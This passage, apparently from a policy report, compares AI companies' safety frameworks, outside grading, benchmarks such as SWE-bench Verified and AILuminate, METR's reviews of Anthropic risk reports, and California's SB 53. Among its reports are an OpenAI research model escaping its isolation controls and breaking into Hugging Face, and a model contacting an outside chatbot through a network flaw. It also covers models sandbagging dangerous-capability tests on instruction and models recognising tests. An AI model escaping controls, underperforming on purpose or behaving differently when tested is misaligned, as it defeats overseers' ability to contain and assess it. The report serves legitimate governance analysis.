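| Timing of tests | Overall risk report every 3 to 6 months | Before staff use and again before release, with monitoring during training | Early-warning tests, meant to act before a model reaches a Critical level |
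| Conditions for halting | No promise to pause | Stop if safeguards are insufficient, with an exception for rivals' conduct | Included in version 3.0, but outside reviewers think the company has weakened its pledge |
| Outside review | Yearly check of procedures; review of risk reports in limited cases | Tests of the most capable models before release; outside assessors on site since November | No clearly independent audit |
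| Who decides | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, with board approval in some cases | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Unclear who could halt a release against the executives' wishes |

### Have the frameworks sunk to the lowest common denominator?

In the first section's invented industry, a unanimous standard was weak because the least willing firm had to accept it. Anthropic did not face this problem at the start because it needed nobody's consent to publish a strict framework. In METR's figures, six of the twelve companies had frameworks that included all nine elements, while the framework of the Canadian company Cohere included four. A single text limited to what all twelve had in common would have covered safeguards on released models, accountability and updates, but would not have required any company to stop.

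A company that starts with a strict framework can later weaken it if its rivals do not follow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. Protecting models from theft by government hackers became an industry recommendation, although Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had.

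Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed some thresholds. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. Governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards alone. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

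Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the revision as a broken promise, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say they were also unhappy at first, partly because a pause would have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They came to see the revision more favourably because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to keep a promise it would not follow. They still feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse.

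The promise had also become conditional long before 2026. The original policy let Anthropic relax its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. Version 2.0, in October 2024, allowed this whenever another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* explains that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment. It also promised to check that overall risk would not rise meaningfully and to stay more protective than the rival.

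The weapon example shows the reasoning behind such exceptions. If a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards, all 200 people can use it, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent almost nothing and the expected number of successes returns to 0.2 a year. But every company can make the same argument, and a company that wants to release a model has reason to exaggerate how little difference its safeguards make. If all six firms in the invented industry could drop to the level of the least careful one, their strictness, which ranges from 2 to 9, would fall to 2, as it would under unanimity.

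That has not happened across the board. The main revisions loosened some requirements and tightened others.

| Revision | Tightened or added | Loosened or removed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Separate reports on whether safeguards work | Exception for rivals' conduct |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 and April 2026 | Coverage of manipulation and misaligned models; earlier warning levels; stronger security against misuse | Weaker pledge to pause, in the Future of Life Institute's assessment |
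| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, including on some unreleased models; public safety goals; a sabotage threshold | Promise to pause; unilateral promise of protection against government hackers |

Google DeepMind said its new warning levels would help it act on a risk before it became critical. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new security standard for misuse as Level 2 on the five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation, with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals or other non-state groups. Anthropic had stopped promising Level 4 two months earlier, so the two companies moved closer together from opposite directions.

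Companies have mostly added reports, tests and categories of risk while weakening their promises to pause even if rivals do not. A company can publish a report at little expense, largely regardless of what its rivals do, but it could lose customers if it paused. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic commits to trying to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, which may raise the standard for inexpensive safeguards.

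In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind all supported the option of a general pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each wanted several companies in several countries to stop at the same time, under terms they could verify. In the first section's safety game, each firm did best by dropping its precautions while the other kept them. Similarly, if nobody can check a joint promise to pause, each company may do best by continuing while the others stop.

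### OpenAI's stricter rules after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI tightened its practices most after an accident of its own. In July 2026, during an internal security test, one of its research models escaped the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

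In September, another model used a flaw in network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A new central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control does not make people give the order any sooner, but jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

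OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's development and use into three stages, which are research, use by staff, and public release. The model has to pass a safety review before each new stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. Once staff start using the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's own code, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model behaving well.

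OpenAI also wants each major training run to have a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes matching those industries' rigour as an aspiration. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another employee must write a report looking for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Here a unanimity rule makes the outcome stricter, because the most cautious reviewer decides whether training can proceed. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and the company was still introducing these rules when it announced them.

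*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of self-policing to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which Boeing employees did much of the safety work for the regulator. Internal reviewers can follow every step and still accept too much risk if they want the product to go ahead. OpenAI has begun to address this by inviting outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and includes rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

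The breach helps explain OpenAI's change of course. A company bears much of the damage when its model breaks into another firm's computers, so it has reason to prevent this even if its rivals do nothing. Chemical companies may have reduced accidents more readily than pollution for the same reason. OpenAI also paused twice in 2026 without assurance that its rivals would, although each pause lasted about two weeks or less. A company that makes a weaker promise to stop may therefore still stop.

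### Why the frameworks look alike

Anthropic credits its own example for the resemblance, writing in 2026 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first one. OpenAI's came out three months later, but Google DeepMind's came out eight months later. The companies also had a common source in METR. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges METR's original proposal, so some of the resemblance does not come from copying Anthropic.

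Shared staff and advisers probably helped the idea spread. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and METR has worked with several companies. But nobody seems to have measured this influence, which is hard to separate from ordinary imitation because people in a small field read each other's documents anyway.

The Frontier Model Forum's reports came too late to explain the frameworks' original design. The forum described the frameworks' common components in late 2024, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all written theirs. The reports may have done more to spread vocabulary and technical methods. One report on safeguards, for example, catalogues approaches such as removing dangerous material from training data, but doesn't cover how companies govern risk. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework links to the forum's technical reports.

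Government requests explain the timing better. The AGORA database of AI policies dates *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* to 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. The second version followed on 4 February 2025, six days before the next summit, in Paris. That same week, OpenAI (2025) published an update presenting its own framework as progress on the earlier summit commitments. The summits gave the companies a deadline and an audience, though these dates do not prove that the companies acted only because governments asked.

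More recently, legal deadlines have shaped what the documents cover. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to meet new rules in California and the European Union. This framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which were not main categories in the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. The companies can therefore become more alike in what the law requires while their voluntary promises still differ.

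These causes probably acted at different times. METR and Anthropic supplied the original form, and the Seoul commitments gave more companies a reason to adopt it. The law is now adding content that some companies had left out.

### How outside experts grade the companies

The AI Safety Index is meant to compare what companies do as well as what they promise. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publishes it twice a year. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Researchers collected public documents and sent the companies a survey, which five answered.

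Seven experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades in each area, and then averaged the six areas.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
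| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The experts criticised the retreat from promises to pause and the lack of measurable thresholds and independent audits, but they still gave Anthropic the best grade for its framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, but they scored only slightly below xAI in that area, largely because of the rules China imposes on them.

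Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, when 2.3 would have kept it at a C+. If four experts had graded each area, raising two of their grades by one step would have closed that gap. Companies also score higher on the index for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement it organised against building superintelligence. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but a company could be careful about safety and still decline to do either.

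A larger limitation is that the institute could not verify most of what companies reported about themselves. It also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's C+ for its framework therefore does not reflect the breach or the stricter rules that followed.

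## Benchmarks and evaluation methods as standards

The safety frameworks in the previous section commit companies to testing their models, but each company largely chooses its own tests. Even so, rivals often publish results on the same ones. Many of these are benchmarks, which are evaluations with fixed tasks and scoring that let people compare models. A benchmark can become a standard without a committee voting on it.

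### Why one published score leads to others

Imagine five companies whose models would score 80, 75, 70, 60 and 50 on a new benchmark. Each can publish its true score or stay silent. If nobody publishes, customers can only assume that each model is about average, which is 67. The three companies with higher scores gain by publishing. Customers then know that the two silent models average 55, so the company with 60 publishes as well, and everyone can guess that the last company has the worst model. Economists call this unravelling. It can happen even if the companies think the benchmark is poor, as long as customers look at it.

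*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies of benchmarks' weaknesses, found that benchmarks often catch on by accident. Developers commonly introduce a benchmark alongside a new model. If the model becomes popular, other researchers use the benchmark to compare their work with the model, whether or not its creators meant it to become a standard. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, became the usual test of image recognition after a competition based on it was unexpectedly successful. Image-processing engineers used a picture from *Playboy* as a test image for decades. In the most credible account, they chose it because someone walked in with a copy of the magazine when they needed an image.

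Once a benchmark is established, the need to compare new results with earlier ones discourages change. Researchers expect each other to report scores on the dominant benchmark, even when a more specialised one would suit the work better, and a new benchmark has no past scores to compare against. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 3,765 benchmarks in which only a small minority came into wide use.

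Benchmarks may also affect which approaches to AI survive. Several older approaches to machine learning faded after about 2014, and two researchers in the review partly blame benchmarks that rewarded accuracy above everything else. Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, reliably became more accurate with more data and computing power. The older approaches might have faded anyway, because deep learning also proved more useful outside the benchmarks.

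Benchmarks create fairly weak lock-in by the tests in the section on keyboards and railways. A company can publish scores on an old benchmark and a new one side by side, which takes only some extra computing time. Unlike keyboard layouts, benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once most models get nearly everything right, the scores no longer separate them, a problem researchers call saturation.

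### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source projects and consists of a real problem report and the code as it stood before a programmer fixed the problem. The model has to write its own fix. It passes if the fix satisfies the hidden tests that accompanied the programmer's version and doesn't break anything that worked before.

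Some tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench were unfair or impossible. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The industry then made it a standard part of model announcements, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also tracks progress in autonomous programming for safety reasons, under its Preparedness Framework.

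Progress had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Many of the tests required details that the task description left out. One called a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

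Those faults put a rough ceiling of 83.6 percent on honest scores. They affect 82 tasks (59.4 percent of 138), or 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark, and the ceiling assumes that a model solves none of these and all of the others. The best model had already scored within 3 points of it.

Models could get past the ceiling by memorizing the answers. The projects are public, so their code and its later fixes end up in companies' training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. They were worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the task description left out. The model had apparently learned about it from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's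 Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce original fixes or details of the task descriptions word for word.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other companies to use a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In eight months, the top score on the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, and others are so loose that they accept incomplete ones. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80 percent must have passed some broken ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation without naming a replacement.

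OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified and was competing on it, so it was hardly a neutral judge. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that also runs benchmarks, labels it "flawed" too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still lists results, based on 484 of the 500 tasks. In February 2026 Epoch substantially upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. A score can change with the scaffold even if the model stays the same. Organisations that run a benchmark differently can still publish numbers that look comparable, so the mismatch can be easier to miss than when two network cards follow different versions of a format and fail to connect.

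### What outlasts a test

The design of SWE-bench has outlasted its tasks. SWE-bench Pro uses harder problems, but it also takes them from the history of software projects and grades answers by running tests. Grading this way is cheap and needs no human marker. But programmers write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. OpenAI found this fault in both benchmarks.

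Software for running evaluations can also outlast any one test. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, released a free program called Inspect in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. If a dataset stops being useful, researchers can replace it and keep the other parts. Inspect also records each run in a log file, so other teams can see what the model did at every step.

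Inspect runs tests that its users choose or write. Developers at the UK AI Security Institute decide what goes into the main program, and outsiders can propose changes or modify their own copies. METR, Epoch AI and other evaluators use it, probably because it saves them from building their own software, which is much the same reason that companies adopted the Model Context Protocol. Using Inspect doesn't commit anyone to testing for a particular danger or to publishing what they find.

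Companies readily copied the practice of announcing benchmark scores, but they have been slower to provide what readers need to check them. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in which only four came with scripts for repeating the results. In another study, the developers of only 9 out of 30 models reported how much the training data overlapped with the test. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that regulators need a standard way to judge whether benchmarks are trustworthy more than they need everyone to use the same ones, which may not be necessary.

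### Shared tests for safety

MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for benchmarks of computing speed, released a common safety test called AILuminate in December 2024. The working group behind it, which included people from AI companies, chip makers and universities, tries to decide by consensus. The test sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and defamation, and other AI models judge whether the answers are safe. To stop developers from training their models on the test, MLCommons published 12,000 prompts for practice and kept another 12,000 secret.

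The grades mostly depend on a comparison with reference models.

| Grade | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all answers |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference rate |
| Fair | Between one and a half and three times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate |

This means the members don't have to argue about how much harm is acceptable. It also lets MLCommons make the test stricter without rewriting it. If the reference models answer 2 percent of prompts unsafely, a chatbot with the same rate gets a "good". If MLCommons then switches to reference models with a rate of 1 percent, that chatbot drops to "fair".

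In the first AILuminate results, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models got a "very good", OpenAI's GPT-4o got a "good", and no model got an "excellent". A company can advertise a good grade, so the benchmark could in principle spread by unravelling. But the first version tested single answers from chatbots. It did not cover the main risks in the safety frameworks, such as a model that can carry out a cyberattack over many steps.

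Tests of dangerous abilities give companies a different incentive. A company may prefer a low score, because a high one can oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while performing normally on harmless questions. Someone other than the developer therefore has to run such tests or at least observe them.

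In the United States, that was partly the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff decide what to test, and companies take part by agreement. CAISI's predecessor arranged in 2024 to examine Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, and in 2025 CAISI published an assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on how to run automated benchmarks, which could stay in use after any one test is retired. But De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the administration reportedly directed CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments. Companies can still learn from results that CAISI shares privately, but customers and rival developers can't compare them.

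### The classified benchmark

That instruction reportedly came days after President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other security and technology officials. The Commerce Department helps develop the process, but the order does not list it among those the director must consult.

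The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a company can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. In early August, the White House said it had finished the framework on time and was talking to many more companies, but it would not disclose the contents, so outsiders couldn't tell what the three companies had asked for or whether they got it. The order classifies only the benchmarking process, so the administration could have published the framework.

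A secret benchmark avoids the problem that ruined SWE-bench Verified, since its questions can't turn up in a model's training data by accident. Companies would also find it harder to prepare a model for a test they haven't seen. But OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro only because it could read them. If the government's benchmark has similar faults, very few people could notice them.

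De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay secret but wants developers to be able to predict, before they finish training, whether a model will need a review. American export controls offer a precedent, having for decades combined public thresholds, such as encryption key length, with classified assessment methods. The obvious public number for AI is the amount of computing power used in training. De Mooy concedes that a company can get around it, for example by improving a model after the main training run with little extra computing power, and so proposes a public threshold for deciding which models to examine and secret tests for examining them.

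De Mooy also doubts that the process has been voluntary in practice. In the two months after the order, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. Companies probably decided that resisting would hurt them more than complying. That would give the benchmark a force that AILuminate lacks, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close plants backed the industry's own inspectors. But nuclear operators, unlike the AI companies, knew what the inspectors expected of them.

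### What METR could learn from Anthropic's risk report

Several companies pledged at the White House in September 2026 to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that this is premature. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Someone who assesses AI risk has to judge an argument and can't simply check it against set rules, as a financial auditor can with a company's accounts.

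Anthropic sets out its arguments in regular risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to remove passages from their review or block it, but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

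METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to make the models behave well. Jurkovic and colleagues judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They could compare the internal and public versions, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

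So the public learned something from even a fairly light review that it could not have learned from Anthropic's own document. But the review could not establish whether Anthropic would have noticed a greater danger, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect one. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and a reviewer who only reads the company's report cannot tell whether this happened.

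Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. In November METR published its findings on another danger, that AI could automate AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for this danger had saturated, which made the company less sure of its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

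Greater access made the findings harder for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust the one METR chose.

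METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) said that some of the company's conclusions might be overconfident. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then wrote an updated review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both versions.

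Evaluators have made more progress in standardising the terms of their work than in standardising how they measure risk. METR begins its recent reviews by stating whether the company removed anything and whether the conclusions depended on what was removed. It used the same kind of statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In late 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR, published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency.

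Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include expertise and a rule that they should not own shares in the company they assess. These overlap with the forum's criteria, so the two may fairly easily agree on written requirements. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, whereas an American nuclear utility could not easily replace INPO.

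## Laws that adopt the industry's standards: California and the European Union

A government can turn an industry's standards into law in two ways. It can require each company to publish a safety policy and fine the company for breaking it. Or it can set a general duty and presume that any company following a named standard has met that duty. California's law on advanced AI mostly uses the first method, and the European Union's AI Act relies heavily on the second.

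California lets each company pick its own level of protection, as chemical companies did under Responsible Care, but the state can punish a company that falls short of it. In the European Union, every company that uses the standard meets the same requirements, but a committee has to agree on them first.

### What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that some reported too little or too inconsistently. The law makes these frameworks compulsory for companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the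 year before.

Each of these companies has to publish a framework covering ten subjects, and then follow it. Many of the subjects, such as capability thresholds, safeguards and protection against theft, were already common in voluntary frameworks. The company also has to explain its approach to using outside assessors, responding to serious incidents, and managing the risks of models that only its own staff use.

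The first subject is how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Governor of California (2025) summarised this as how the company "has incorporated" them, but the statute requires less. It doesn't name any standards or define consensus, and a company can explain its approach without adopting any particular practice. The clause could still matter if a group such as the Frontier Model Forum writes down a practice that most of its members follow, because a company that ignored the practice would find the omission awkward to explain.

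The companies must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or be seriously hurt. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability the state can enforce.

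### What a broken promise costs

A large developer that breaks its own framework, misses a required report or makes a materially false statement about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case.

This closes a gap that weakened Do Not Track, where websites could avoid punishment by promising nothing. A large AI developer in California has to promise something, but it decides how much, and a more demanding framework gives it more ways to break the law. It can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic could drop its promise to pause as long as it explained why.

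The $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size, less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue even for the smallest that qualifies. If a company would lose $50 million in sales by delaying a model for a month to keep a promise, a single fine for breaking that promise would equal only 2 percent of the sales it saved. Several violations would cost more. A public lawsuit could also drive away customers, so the law probably depends more on publicity than on fines.

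*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, looked at SB 53 a year after it passed. It describes a division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. It found that previously hypothetical risks were now documented. Models had exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. The report concluded that California still needed to improve how it evaluates models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

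Most of these needs concern the government's ability to check what companies tell it. The report also predicts that early decisions, such as how detailed a framework must be, will shape California's approach for years. It is partly an insider's view, because people who worked on it have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports.

### Which bills became law

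SB 53 was California's second attempt. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compared six state bills with the European rules and two voluntary schemes. It found that the strictest bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

| | California SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
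|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed in 2024 | Law | Law | Law | Voluntary code |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside evaluation | Required | Company discloses whether it used any | Company discloses whether it used any | Required | Required, with exceptions |
| Usual time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

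SB 1047 would also have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. SB 53 dropped these duties and the shutdown rule. Its sponsors added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. New York's bill also lost its outside evaluations and its protection for whistleblowers.

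Lobbying may not be the only reason. Companies already had published frameworks, so legislators could see how they worked, whereas nobody had tried a compulsory shutdown rule. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports compulsory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. In vetoing SB 1047, Newsom also objected that a law focused on the largest models could create "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. But a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold, so this objection cannot have been decisive.

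CSIS calls the most widely accepted measures the "minimum common denominator" that the interested parties could agree on. This differs slightly from the unanimity rule in the first section's invented industry, because no company had a formal veto in Sacramento. Still, the leading companies had already accepted the measures that survived everywhere: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and safeguards. Making these measures compulsory therefore mainly affects companies that lag behind.

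Illinois is an exception, since it made outside evaluation mandatory in 2026 despite the industry's success elsewhere. Companies' existing practices therefore influenced the laws that passed but did not limit what those laws could require.

### Why the 10²⁶ threshold misses capable models

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 33 trillion tokens therefore needs

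6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

SB 53 counts computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes toward its threshold. The threshold comes from President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order. The federal government has since rescinded the order, but most of the state bills still use its threshold.

Based on Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, and about fifteen more with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶, including some that set new capability records (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic later clarified that this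 figure includes reinforcement learning, so it can be compared with the statute's threshold. A commenter there noted that the largest Claude models may still exceed the threshold.

One such model is enough to make a company of Anthropic's size a large frontier developer. But the compulsory framework only has to cover the company's frontier models, so most Claude models released in 2026 seem to fall outside it, though Anthropic can include them voluntarily.

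The most serious known accident was the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's research model. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the breach, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blaming the lack of coverage on the law's reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold.

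Even with a lower threshold, however, SB 53 might not have counted a break-in during a security test as a critical safety incident. The law defines these incidents mainly by death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

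Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It expects the change to affect its own models more than most rivals', because it believes it trains more efficiently. But any fixed threshold becomes less useful as training improves. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after that. Lowering the threshold tenfold would keep models of that ability covered for only a little over two years.

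### Who can change the threshold

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) anticipated this problem in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. They warned that early policy choices can constrain later ones for a long time, and advised lawmakers to provide ways to update a threshold or replace the metric it uses.

SB 53 only partly does this. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. The European Union's AI Office has more freedom because it can apply the strictest duties to a particular model below the European threshold of 10²⁵.

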